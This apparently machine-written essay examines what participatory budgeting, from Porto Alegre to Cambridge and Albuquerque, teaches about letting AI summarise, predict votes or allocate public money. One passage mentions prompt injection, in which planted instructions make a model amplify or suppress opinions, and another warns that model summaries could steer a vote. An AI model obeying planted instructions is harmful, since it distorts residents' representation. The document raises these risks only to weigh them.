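# What participatory budgeting teaches about using AI in contested public spending

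## How participatory budgeting works and where AI enters it

Participatory budgeting (PB) is a process in which residents propose, discuss and usually vote on how a government spends part of its budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre ran the first full version in 1989, and thousands of towns, regions and schools have since adopted some form of it. In recent years governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in citizen participation, mostly to sort and summarise what residents write. AI systems can also predict how people would vote and propose which projects to fund, which raises the question of how much of the decision they should take over. This question is hardest when spending is contested, meaning that people disagree because they rank needs, places or groups differently, and not only because they lack facts. PB programmes have dealt with this kind of disagreement for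 more than three decades, nearly always without AI.

### One yearly cycle

*Participatory budgeting*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), divides the process into four phases. Residents develop ideas, experts and participants check their feasibility, the community decides, and the authorities build the winning projects while participants monitor the work. Local rules vary a good deal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has run participatory budgeting since 2014, publishes its rules in enough detail to follow one cycle from start to finish.

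Cambridge opened its thirteenth cycle in August 2026 with $500,000 to spend. *What Ideas Do You Have to Improve Cambridge?* (City of Cambridge, 2026) invited ideas online and by email, telephone or post until 11 October. The previous cycle brought in more than 1,100 ideas, far more than a ballot can hold, so they had to be screened. More than 70 volunteer residents, known as delegates, worked in four committees to turn them into 20 proposals, according to the City of Cambridge. Over about three months, delegates visit sites and ask city staff what each idea would cost and whether the city could carry it out. Staff then review the proposals and, with the City Manager, approve the final 20.

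Formal rules exclude some ideas regardless of merit. A project may cost no more than the whole fund and must fit existing city policy. A programme can run for three years at most. Construction has to take place on city-owned land, so a shelter on land that belongs to the regional transit authority is ineligible, however many residents want it.

In this version, the delegates do most of the sustained discussion. Other residents see the proposals as a finished list in March, when anyone aged 12 or over, citizen or not, can choose up to five of the 20 without ranking them. This is an approval ballot, on which voters mark every project they support, here up to a limit. In March 2026, 10,172 residents voted.

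*Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off* (Metcalf, 2026), an article in the local newspaper Cambridge Day, reports that the city funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Researchers call this method a greedy rule, and other rules can produce a different set of winners from the same ballots. The City of Cambridge reports that nine projects won a total of $1,032,000 in 2026, including $200,000 for street safety and $100,000 to repair sidewalks around trees.

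Work on the winning projects starts in the next fiscal year, and the city keeps a public tracker of their progress. This stage can be slow. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, a growers' market ranked first among 243 entries in a 2025 pilot, and officials cut the ribbon on 9 June 2026, according to the City of Albuquerque's *Participatory Budgeting*. Frederick (2026) reported for the local public radio station, in *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*, that the market had still not opened two months later.

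### From Porto Alegre to small project funds

The first participatory budgeting programme began in Porto Alegre after Olívio Dutra of the Workers' Party became mayor in 1989. Officials commonly traded public favours for votes, and the new administration wanted to open up that system and move money to poor districts. Residents debated priorities in neighbourhood assemblies, and their representatives then worked with officials on a budget for the whole city. The process covered about 17 per cent of the city's budget in 1992 and 21 per cent in 1999.

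By 2001, more than 100 Brazilian cities had adopted participatory budgeting, and its purpose changed as it spread abroad. Kotanidis and Recchia, citing the democracy researcher Oliver Escobar, say it began as a radical political strategy and became a neutral tool for better governance and public trust. Parties of the centre and centre-right now support it too. In the usual later version, people vote on small projects paid for from a fund whose size officials fix in advance. In Brazil, meanwhile, Porto Alegre's process ran until 2017, and most other cities have dropped theirs since the 2020 municipal elections.

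The most thorough count dates from 2019, when a volunteer survey, the World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting, found between 11,690 and 11,825 cases in 71 countries. *Europe 2019* (World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting, 2019) put Europe's share at about 39 per cent. National laws explain part of the spread. Poland, for example, has required PB in 66 cities under a 2018 law. *PB World Atlas 2021* (World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting, 2021) counts cases in schools, universities and companies as well as governments, but excludes consultations because participants' choices must be binding. Figures for cities alone are rougher. *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque* (Frederick, 2026) gives more than 7,000, and the City of Cambridge gives more than 7,500.

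The sums are usually a small part of what a city spends. Kotanidis and Recchia report that Paris set aside about 5 per cent of its capital fund, or at least €500 million over five years, and that Sicily has required its municipalities since 2014 to put at least 2 per cent of their budgets through PB. In Albuquerque's District 6, the $1.7 million available in 2026 was about 1 per cent of the city's annual infrastructure budget. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the cities, but all are far below Porto Alegre's one-fifth.

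In 2026, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set aside $500,000 for participatory budgeting, half of the previous year's fund and a quarter of the record $2 million it offered in its tenth cycle. Officials were looking for savings because commercial property values and income from building permits had fallen, and they plan to return to $1 million over the next few years. The budget director, Taha Jennings, told Cambridge Day that the real benefit lies more in civic engagement than in the dollar amount, which is a very different goal from moving money to poor districts.

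Albuquerque, by contrast, expanded participatory budgeting. District 6 completed a second round after its pilot, and a second of the city's nine council districts began its own process in September with another $1.7 million. That is all the money the district's councillor has to allocate, according to KUNM's *Another Albuquerque City Council district to pilot participatory budgeting* (2026).

Each of Chicago's 50 alders (ward councillors) receives $1.5 million a year for local works, according to CBS News' *Chicago alders get $1.5 million for their wards each year* (2026). American PB began in the city in 2009, when Joe Moore, alderman of the 49th Ward, became the first elected official in the country to let constituents decide such spending, according to WGBH's *Chicago Ward Gives Budgetary Power to the People* (2012). Each alder still chooses whether to use PB. The 40th Ward puts $1 million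 of its $1.5 million to a vote, but only a few alders go that far, CBS News found.

### Three jobs for AI

People have proposed three jobs for AI in this cycle, and the jobs differ in how close they come to the decision itself.

Delegates or staff need summaries after ideas are collected, when there are 1,100 submissions to read, and again whenever residents comment on proposals. The usual tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, summarise and write it. The model groups similar submissions, names the themes and writes a short account of each, which the delegates or staff then work from.

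AI is used to predict what people want mainly at the voting stage. A model uses a person's earlier answers, or facts such as age and neighbourhood, to estimate which projects that person would vote for. An estimate that replaces the person's own vote is called an AI proxy. Organisers could also use these predictions before the vote to see which proposals are likely to get support.

To propose an allocation, an AI system would take in the proposals, their costs and whatever evidence it has of residents' wishes, and return a list of projects that fits the budget. It could do this before the ballot, as a draft for people to amend, or after it, in place of the count. A counting rule does a similar job, but anyone who has the ballots can apply a published rule and check the result, whereas an LLM's list may depend on considerations that nobody fixed beforehand.

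Governments most often use AI in citizen participation to summarise text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collected 50 uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries for a 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. Its main chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, sorts them into nine kinds. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that collaborated on the study, gives the counts in a short version under the same title (2026). Fifteen are "sense-making", the OECD's term for analysing and summarising large amounts of text. Nine are chatbots that answer residents' questions, and eight are translation. No other kind has more than four.

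In one of the sense-making cases, researchers tested language software in 2021 on Decide Madrid, a platform where the city's residents make proposals and vote on them. Madrid also uses the platform for PB. The software suggested proposals that matched a user's interests, grouped users with similar interests and summarised the comments under each proposal. The OECD reports that users suffered less from information overload, but that the summaries of comments still needed work.

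None of the nine kinds covers predicting individual votes or drafting a budget. The OECD uses "simulation" to mean pictures and scenarios, such as a view of a street after rebuilding, not simulated voters. It foresees AI agents that citizens would own and configure to express their preferences in a participatory process, but it treats these as a future possibility and describes present uses of agents in participation as very limited. The Bertelsmann Stiftung lists the risk that "synthetic citizens" could replace participation.

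A city's budget office could adopt AI to help allocate money without the city's PB programme ever deciding to. The OECD notes that governments already use AI elsewhere in their work to compare policy options and optimise the use of resources.

These counts are better evidence of what governments have tried than of how common each use is today. The OECD found its cases through desk research and warns that they do not represent all uses of AI in participation. None of the examples it gives dates for is later than 2025, and the technology has moved quickly since.

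### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Suppose a town has $300,000 left and two requests. People on the north side want a footbridge over a stream, and people on the south side want new paving on their street. If one resident thinks the bridge will cost $200,000 and another thinks $350,000, they disagree about facts, and a builder's quote can settle it. Now suppose they agree that either project would cost $300,000, and agree on how many people cross the stream and how many trip on the broken paving. They may still disagree about values, which a quote can't settle, because one puts children who walk to school first and the other thinks the south side has waited longest.

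Real disputes over spending usually involve both facts and values. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's 2017 *CDOT Aldermanic Menu Program Audit* found that the equal sum given to each ward, then $1.32 million, bore no relation to what the ward's streets needed. Measured against need, the gap between the best-funded and worst-funded wards was $9.3 million. How much repair a street needs is largely a matter of fact, and the auditors wanted the city's transport department to plan such works itself. Whether wards should receive equal sums or sums based on need is a matter of values. Even measuring need involves some judgement, such as whether a cracked pavement outside a clinic counts for more than one outside a bar.

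The distinction matters for AI because better information can resolve only part of a dispute. A model that estimates costs well can settle how much the bridge would cost. A model that predicts votes well might show that 60 per cent of residents prefer the bridge, which would also be a fact, though one about what people value. It would not settle whether the 60 per cent should get the whole sum this year or the other 40 per cent should have a turn.

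### From small funds to whole budgets

Much of the evidence on participatory budgeting comes from funds like those in Cambridge and Albuquerque, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to a whole budget.

Small funds mostly pay for additions. A Cambridge resident whose favourite project loses goes without a better basketball court but keeps the fire service and the schools. A vote on the whole budget would include cuts to services that people rely on, public employees' pay, taxes and debt. Losing would hurt more, and organised groups would have stronger reasons to try to control the process. Spending decisions would also depend on one another far more. Voters can judge a row of trees and a bike lane separately, but a new school commits the city to paying teachers for decades, and a ballot that asks people to mark five projects gives them no way to account for such links.

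Officials also settle the broadest questions before a small-fund vote begins. Cambridge residents choose among projects, but city officials halved the fund. In Chicago, voters decide how to spend their ward's share, but they don't vote on the equal division of money among wards. Records of such votes therefore contain little information about how residents would weigh schools against policing, or one district against another, and an AI model trained on them would have the same limitation.

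About 85 per cent of the cases in the 2019 atlas are in countries with immature democracies. Kotanidis and Recchia suggest that participatory budgeting in these countries may legitimise the regime and release social tension. High participation there does not necessarily mean that people elsewhere would trust the same procedure with larger sums.

Larger stakes might draw in people who ignore a $500,000 fund, and would give journalists and auditors more reason to watch. Porto Alegre, where residents helped decide about a fifth of the city's budget, is the closest thing to a test, but it relied on neighbourhood assemblies and a committed governing party, and it had no AI. The recent AI cases come largely from consultations and discussions. Elected representatives keep the final decision after these, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* acknowledges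 of participation in general. There is therefore very little direct evidence on AI in a binding public vote over a large share of a budget.

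## Four views of how much AI should decide

There is little direct evidence on AI in binding budget votes, so arguments about how much it should decide start from what people think is wrong with public decisions today. Some think people in large groups have no good way to talk to one another. Others think the main problem is that most people never take part. A third group doubts that a population has a single collective will to discover. A fourth blames small funds and official control, which software does not change. Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

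### AI should help people find common ground

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, start from evidence on citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public learns about an issue and discusses it in small groups. They cite studies in which participants learned facts, moved to more considered positions and became more willing to accept outcomes they had not wanted.

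Cities have to trade the quality of discussion against the number of residents who take part. An assembly usually has 50 to 200 members and needs facilitators, a venue and payment for people's time. Written consultations and town halls include far more people, but participants mostly state their own views without responding to others, and those with time and confidence do most of the talking.

Enríquez and colleagues think LLMs can ease this trade-off, because much of the cost of discussion is the human labour of reading, sorting and moderating. A model can ask people to explain the reasons for their opinions, group thousands of contributions to show the range of views, and keep exchanges civil. Each extra participant then requires computing time instead of staff time, and the price of a given quality of computing has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

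They put a firm limit on this mediator. AI may find agreement in what people have already said, but they are wary of AI that writes the consensus itself. In the town with $300,000 left, a model could stay within the limit by noticing that people on both sides of the stream worry about children walking to school. A model that drafted a compromise for everyone to sign might replace the discussion, leaving residents with an agreement but without the learning that makes one worth having. The three also accept the advice of the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, to keep LLMs at a distance from formal decisions.

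Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, goes further. It writes a group statement from members' individual opinions and revises it after they criticise it.

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, recommends a simpler tool. When rules for ride-sharing companies divided the Taiwanese public, the government used an online platform called Polis. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, explains that each participant saw short statements from other people and could agree, disagree or pass. Nobody could reply, so people had to gain support by finding wording their opponents could accept. Statements that won support across opposed groups became shared proposals, which then went to stakeholders and regulators for slower work. Polis identifies those groups through statistical analysis of the votes, which does not require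 an LLM. Tang wants New York to listen to residents in a similar way, and to use AI to connect them with the city workers who can solve their problems, not to replace those workers.

Some of the theory comes from the political scientist Hélène Landemore. Enríquez and colleagues place her work on "open democracy" in a tradition that bases legitimacy on reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. Lazar and Manuali name her among those who think LLMs could do a lot to reinvigorate democratic institutions.

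A city like Cambridge, Massachusetts, could use AI tools to open its delegates' discussions to everyone. The tools would translate, sort and moderate comments from thousands of people and identify proposals with supporters in several neighbourhoods. Residents would then vote as they do today.

Contested spending is a hard case for this approach because common ground may not exist. If the town can afford either the footbridge or the paving, a mediator can help only by finding a third option, such as a cheaper bridge and half the paving. Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics is short of such options. They suspect that people sometimes endorse an AI-written statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreements. They point out that participants in these experiments are like a jury, in that the questions they discuss mostly don't affect their own interests. Someone whose street is at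 stake may be much less willing to change position.

Sharoff (2026) reports in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that groups using the Habermas Machine tended to shift towards the majority's position, and that Germans in a separate survey were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. If minorities gave way in budget discussions without gaining anything, or if many residents stayed away, the case for an AI mediator would be much weaker. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that parts of such systems have been shown to work in carefully designed settings, but that the evidence does not yet show reliable performance in ordinary use.

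### AI should represent people and divide the money fairly

Better discussion does not help people who don't take part. Only about one in ten Cambridge residents voted in March 2026, and the voters may want different things from everyone else. If a model could estimate the wishes of nonvoters, such as night-shift workers who never heard about the vote, those wishes would at least carry some weight.

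César Hidalgo calls this idea augmented democracy. Each citizen would have a "digital twin", a model of their political preferences that could take part in far more decisions than a busy person can. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo, describes simple twins made from people's demographics and their choices between pairs of policies.

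Supporters of AI proxies can point out that elected representatives also act for people they have mostly never met, and often do it badly. Lazar and Manuali oppose AI proxies on the whole, but concede that good ones could follow citizens' preferences more faithfully than politicians do. Citizens might get some of the benefits of taking part directly, with no more effort than elections now require.

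In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) have an LLM act as a "social planner" that chooses which participatory budgeting projects to fund, given their costs and a total budget. In one version, the model is also given the projects each voter approved. In another, it is given descriptions of voters' wishes in ordinary language. In the hardest version, it is given only facts about the voters, such as their age, sex and education, and must infer what they want.

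The planner's goal is always to find the affordable set of projects with the most total approvals. Damle and Faltings compare its choices with a greedy rule that funds projects in order of approvals per unit of cost. Under that rule, a $100,000 project with 50 approvals comes before a $300,000 project with 120, because the more expensive project gets only 40 approvals per $100,000. Damle and Faltings report that models given only facts about the voters sometimes did as well as models given the votes.

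But the largest total may not be a fair division, because a majority that agrees on everything can take the whole fund. Damle and Faltings don't claim to have solved this. The nearest candidate for a provable guarantee of fairness is generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues set out in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Social choice theory uses mathematics to study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It normally starts with a fixed list of options, but in the generative version an LLM also writes options.

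The aim is a short list, or slate, of statements that represents a population. The LLM predicts how much a person would like a statement and writes new statements to suit a particular group. A separate procedure uses these predictions and statements to build a slate that satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose that five statements have to represent 100 people. Any 20 people are then numerous enough to deserve one of the five. If all 20 would rate some statement at 8 out of 10 or higher, the procedure must assign at least one of them a statement from the slate that he or she also rates at 8 or higher.

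The procedure provably meets this condition with high probability, as long as the LLM does both jobs accurately. The model needs to write only for samples of people. The sample size the proof requires grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of statements but does not depend on population size, which makes the method attractive for a whole city.

Later work extends the idea. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present a system called the Proportional Slate Engine. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness standard called Nash welfare to each fragment of text as the model writes it. Nash welfare multiplies people's levels of satisfaction together, so a text that leaves anyone's satisfaction close to zero scores badly.

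PB has a similar rule for choosing projects with prices rather than statements of opinion. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly pay for them. A city could interview a sample of residents, predict votes for everyone who did not cast one, and apply this rule to the real and predicted votes together. It could also let people inspect the proxy that votes for them, and correct it or vote for themselves.

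Most of the risk lies in the predictions. A proof that a division is fair to predicted preferences applies to real people only if the predictions are good. Random errors in thousands of proxies may largely cancel out, but if a model consistently underestimates how much older tenants want a clinic, even the fairest counting rule will underfund it. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* also warns that some people have much richer data than others for building a good twin. In 2024 it judged LLMs unready for full use, and they have improved a great deal since. But Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, still stresses the need for accurate representation, faithful aggregation and protection against manipulation. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads in order to amplify some opinions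 or suppress others.

Even accurate proxies record what people want before anyone has argued with them, but Lazar and Manuali think people should have the chance to change their minds by meeting those who disagree. This objection is stronger against using proxies to replace active voters than against using them to represent people who would otherwise have no influence.

### AI should lay out the disagreement and leave the choice to people

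Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that it has no fixed content apart from the procedure used to measure it. Mediator and proxy systems both seem to rest on the opposite assumption, that a population wants something definite that can be found.

The argument begins with an example about candidates, applied here to projects. Seven residents rank a footbridge, paving and a playground. Four put the bridge first, paving second and the playground last. Two prefer paving, then the playground, then the bridge, and one prefers the playground, then paving, then the bridge. If the city counts only first choices, the bridge wins with four of the seven. The Borda count, another standard method, uses the same rankings but gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so paving wins with nine points to the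 bridge's eight.

People may also answer differently in public than in secret, or when the list of options changes. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, while an open vote makes them answerable to their neighbours, and it isn't obvious which answer is the real one. Finally, political theorists don't agree on what a general will would be.

Revel and Pénigaud still see value in measuring opinion, because people can't govern themselves without some picture of what others think, and some pictures are better than others. They compare a good one to a compass, which helps a group navigate but doesn't prescribe the route. They propose "AI reflectors", which would help people think through their opinions in their own words and then describe where a group agrees, where it can't be reconciled, and why. They hope these tools would uncover hidden common ground, so they share some of the aims of Enríquez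 and colleagues. But they rule out using the result as a binding decision.

Revel and Pénigaud ask why we should prefer a crude vote to a subtle model if no procedure, including voting, reveals the true will of the people. They answer that everyone can see that a vote counts people equally, and can see that everyone else sees it, while nobody can check that an LLM weighted each person's words equally. Officials, unlike models, can also be held responsible for their decisions. And if people came to believe that a system was wiser than they were, they might lose the confidence to overrule it.

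This argument is strong against letting an LLM return a list of winning projects, but weaker against a published counting rule. AI proxies fall somewhere in between, because the way votes are counted can be public even when it is unclear how the AI predicted each person's vote.

Lazar and Manuali reach a similar conclusion by asking what democracy is for. The values they list include equal standing, a chance to take part, and conciliation, by which they mean helping people with conflicting interests to live together. They argue that a way of settling such conflicts should be simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and they think a majority vote with protection for minorities meets those requirements. If the south side loses its paving in a vote, officials can show residents the count, but if officials followed an LLM, they would have trouble showing that a different wording of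 the instructions would have produced the same result. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, and some of their complaints about the models' abilities are out of date, but this argument does not depend on how capable the models are.

They would rather see LLMs help in what they call the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue and hold officials to account. They also accept that models could one day summarise responses to government consultations, if there are much better tests of the summaries' accuracy.

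*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows disagreement without trying to remove it. An AI interviewer asks people about their lives and their views on a policy. A chart then places each person on a scale from opposition to support, and users can listen to recordings of the experiences behind different positions. The tool predicts these positions, as AI proxies do, but users can dispute their own. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the chart saw decisions as more legitimate, even though these went against their stated preferences.

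A city that took this approach would send voters a plain account of each dispute along with the ballot, without recommending a choice. For the bridge and the paving, it might set out the agreed facts, explain why each side puts its own project first, and let voters hear from both sides.

Such an account could still do harm or fail to help. Fulay and colleagues found that seeing other people's views sometimes made divisions more obvious and did not consistently make participants want to talk to one another. Describing a dispute also means choosing which positions count as sides and which reasons deserve space, so a model could steer the vote without recommending anything. If the people who then vote are unrepresentative, a clear account of the disagreement does not correct that.

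### Power and money come first

Celina Su, a scholar of urban politics at the City University of New York, joined the steering committee of the city's PB programme when it began in 2011. She admires much of what she saw, but in her 2014 article *Participatory Budgeting in New York City* she points out that residents controlled about $25 million in a city with a capital budget of $6 billion. Council districts also tend to be either rich or poor, so a vote within one district can move little money from rich people to poor people.

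Officials also shape what residents can ask for. *Beyond Inclusion* (Su, 2017) describes how people began by talking about what their neighbourhoods needed but soon turned to what city agencies would call feasible. A former organiser, herself a lawyer, needed a law firm's help to navigate the process. One delegate who wanted to propose a jobs programme learned to "think small".

In her book *Budget Justice* (2025), Su argues that ordinary people should have the resources and power to meet their basic needs. In an interview with the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at her university, she says that some agencies "reverse lobby" residents by bringing a list of projects they could not finish because of budget cuts and asking residents to pay for them out of the PB fund.

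*Participatory Budgeting as if Emancipation Mattered*, a 2014 article by the sociologists Baiocchi and Ganuza, sets out the theory behind this view. It separates PB's communicative side, the meetings where residents propose and argue, from its empowerment side, the arrangements that turn their decisions into public works. Porto Alegre had both. Its government closed nearly every other route to city investment, so rich and organised residents had to make their case in the assemblies like everyone else. A new planning office stood above the ordinary departments and protected residents' decisions until the work was done. Each department had to send staff to meetings to help people draw up workable projects. A council of participants' representatives could change the rules of the process, including the social justice criteria that guided investment.

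Baiocchi and Ganuza argue that as participatory budgeting spread around the world, places adopted the meetings but mostly didn't give residents the power that originally came with them. They offer four tests for any programme. Is it the main way to get public money, or one of many? How much of the budget does it cover, and how important is that part? How directly do residents' decisions bind officials? Can participants change the rules? Laura Pin used this framework in *Does Participatory Budgeting Lead to Local Empowerment?* and found a mixed record in Chicago. Cambridge would probably do badly on at least the first two tests, since its fund is small and residents have many other ways to approach the city.

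None of these works is about AI, but their arguments apply to it. Staff can still reject any of the residents' ideas after they have been perfectly summarised, and the city can shrink a small fund again however proportionally it is divided. AI might even make matters worse by letting a government modernise the visible part of the process without giving up any control. Baiocchi and Ganuza mainly fear that PB will be reduced to "a simple process of revelation of individual preferences", which is close to what AI proxies do.

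On this view, before a city spends money on software, it should let residents decide a larger and more important part of its budget, limit officials' power to alter the results, and let participants revise the rules. Residents can use even a small fund to press for more. Su describes residents who proposed a "down payment" on an accessible subway station, knowing it would not cover the work. The city then paid the rest.

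Evidence that new tools changed who benefits, while the money and the powers of officials stayed the same, would count against this view. An LLM that explained the eligibility rules and helped to answer an agency's objections could give any resident some of the help that the organiser got from a law firm. The record of earlier software is less encouraging. Su reports that in one New York district, a fifth of all ideas but more than half of the winning projects were submitted online, and that across the city the online platform mostly attracted white, well-educated and better-off residents. The view would also be weaker if cities with large funds and strong resident control got no better results than other cities. Even a powerful assembly with a large budget would need some way to read thousands of ideas and count votes, so the view of Su, Baiocchi and Ganuza does not make the other arguments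 unnecessary.

### Where the four views part

Anyone who wants AI to mediate or describe a dispute needs its summaries to be faithful. Enríquez and colleagues treat the loss of minority views in summaries as a serious technical problem that researchers should fix. Lazar and Manuali want to hold models to a higher standard than human staff, because a person can answer for mistakes and one model's slant can recur in every city that uses it. Whether a summary is faithful is mostly a question of fact, and tests can settle much of it. Faithfulness matters less to Su, since officials can ignore even an accurate summary.

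A deeper dispute is over who decides the options. Damle and Faltings give their model a finished list of projects, while the guarantee in *Generative Social Choice* covers statements that a model has helped to write. Revel and Pénigaud hope that open-ended contributions would free people from the questions organisers choose for them, though someone would still have to write the model's instructions. Su's evidence suggests that much of the contest is settled before a ballot exists. If she is right, even a perfect method of choosing among the final 20 projects would leave those earlier decisions unchanged.

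The writers also disagree about what discussion adds. Enríquez and colleagues think it changes what people want, and that well-designed online formats can match meetings in person. Lazar and Manuali think that willingness to compromise depends on being in the same room. Su saw a man from a wealthier neighbourhood drop his own proposal during an in-person discussion after hearing that older tenants in public housing had nowhere to do their laundry. AI proxies leave out such exchanges. How much that matters depends on how often discussion changes people's priorities and whether the change lasts.

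Whether anyone can represent absent people depends partly on accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing predictions with real votes, and partly on why voting matters. People who value voting because it registers interests may accept a good prediction as a substitute, but no prediction, however accurate, will satisfy those who value it because citizens authorise what is done in their name.

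Mathematics can show that a counting rule meets a stated standard, but not that the standard is the right one. Generative social choice and the Method of Equal Shares give equal weight to each person. Porto Alegre instead deliberately gave priority to districts that were poor or lacked basic services. A resident of a neglected district could reasonably call equal shares unfair, and a resident of a comfortable one could say the same of Porto Alegre's criteria. Rules that contain no social criteria can be disputed in a similar way, as Revel and Pénigaud's example of seven voters shows.

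Explanations differ on why losers accept a decision. They may accept it because they took part in a fair discussion, because a proportional rule gave them a share, because they could check the count and had heard the other side's reasons, or because they had real power and could try to change the rules next year. In a small programme, they may also accept it because too little was at stake to fight over.

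## Does resident control change where the money goes?

Su, Baiocchi and Ganuza want cities to give residents more money and power before spending on software. Their case is strongest if residents spend public money differently from officials, and if the difference helps people whose needs would otherwise go unmet. Researchers have tested this by comparing places that adopted participatory budgeting with places that did not. But mayors and councillors usually choose whether to adopt it, and those who adopt it may already have different priorities.

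The usual remedy, called difference-in-differences, is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose health's share of spending rises from 11 to 15 per cent in cities that adopt PB, and from 11 to 13 per cent in other cities. The adopting cities would probably have gained two points anyway, so the estimated effect is the other two. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as geography. It fails if something else changes in the adopting cities at the same time, such as the election of a mayor who cares more about clinics.

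### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, Gonçalves (2013) applied this method to Brazil from 1990 to 2004. Because many municipalities split during those years, Gonçalves tracked 3,650 areas with constant borders, 228 of which used PB at some point. Gonçalves also controlled for the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends within each state.

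Areas with participatory budgeting gave health and sanitation about 3 percentage points more of their budgets, a large increase on an average share of 11 per cent in 1990. Total spending per person did not change significantly, and the extra money came mainly from housing and urban works, education and culture, and administration. Infant deaths fell by about 2 for every 1,000 infants. This is consistent with the higher spending on sanitation, because poor sanitation spreads waterborne diseases, to which infants are especially vulnerable.

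The areas that adopted PB were already richer, better educated and more urban. When Gonçalves compared them only with areas of similar income or education, the estimated effect on spending shrank to about 2 points. It was 1.2 points when the comparison included only adopters and relied on differences in when they used PB. In both tests, the estimated reduction in infant deaths was about 1 per 1,000 births and only weakly significant. Because the estimates shrank as the comparisons became fairer, part of the original gap probably had nothing to do with PB. The smaller estimates are a better guide, and they would still mean lives saved. A reduction of that size would be a small part of the wider improvement in Brazil, where infant mortality fell from 48 to 33 per 1,000 births between 1991 and 2000.

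Gonçalves concludes that governments moved money towards what residents asked for. Records from Porto Alegre support this only in part. The city's assemblies ranked basic sanitation among their top three priorities every year from 1992 to 1999. But housing came first in five of the thirteen years to 2004, and across Brazil participatory budgeting was associated with a smaller budget share for housing and urban works. Porto Alegre may not be typical, and municipal accounts usually record street paving, another popular choice, under health and sanitation.

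Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied the 253 Brazilian municipalities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. They compared municipalities that had participatory budgeting (PB) with similar ones that did not, matching them on population, wealth, politics and location. PB was associated with 6 per cent more spending per person on health and sanitation and 11 per cent lower infant mortality. They also estimated results separately for mayors from the Workers' Party, which had started PB in Porto Alegre.

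| Estimates by Touchton and Wampler | Health and sanitation spending per person per year (reais) | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| PB and a Workers' Party mayor | 812 | 23 |
| PB and a mayor from another party | 275 | 26 |
| No PB, Workers' Party mayor | 234 | 27 |
| No PB, mayor from another party | 192 | 29 |

The mortality figures suggest that PB helped under any mayor, and most under mayors from the party that believed in it. The spending figures deserve less weight because they imply a gap of 43 per cent even under mayors from other parties, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 6 per cent.

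Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A city whose politics had shifted in favour of the poor might have adopted PB and built clinics because of that shift. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, using data from 1991 to 2000, found no dramatic improvement in well-being and only small reductions in extreme poverty.

National policy is another possible cause. In 2000 Brazil amended its constitution to make municipalities spend a minimum amount on health. *Does Increasing Public Spending in Health Improve Health?* (Clarke, Rocha and Szklo, 2024) found that the extra spending reduced infant deaths. This makes the claimed effect of PB more believable, because it shows that municipal health spending can save infants' lives. But the amendment could also account for some of that effect, if it required larger increases from cities with PB than from others. It can't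 explain all of it, because health's share of the budget was already rising faster after 1996 in the PB-adopting areas Gonçalves studied.

Neither Gonçalves nor Touchton and Wampler could measure which residents gained within each city. Touchton and Wampler cite research in Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte that found more spending in poor communities than in middle-class and rich ones. But many Brazilian programmes use a "quality of life index" that gives poorer neighbourhoods more money per person. Residents therefore voted under rules that already favoured the poor, so a city that copied only the vote might get a different result.

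### New York's poorest areas

In New York, each council member has a discretionary budget for capital projects and can let residents decide how to spend part of it through participatory budgeting (PB). *Shifting Priorities* (Hagelskamp, Silliman and colleagues, 2020) compared spending from 2009 to 2018 in council districts with and without PB, and examined changes within districts. After a district adopted PB, larger shares of its discretionary money went on average to schools, streets and traffic, and public housing. Smaller shares went to parks and recreation, and to preserving and developing other housing.

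Residents seem to have different priorities from council members. The main doubt is whether the council members who volunteered for participatory budgeting were already moving towards funding schools and safer streets. The kind of project is also weak evidence of who benefits, because a renovated school can be in a rich or a poor area.

Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding*, looked instead at where the money was spent. They divided council districts into census tracts, the small areas used for population statistics, and compared tracts with different incomes. Their control group was districts that adopted PB later. This is fairer than a comparison with districts that never joined, though council members who joined early may still have differed from those who waited.

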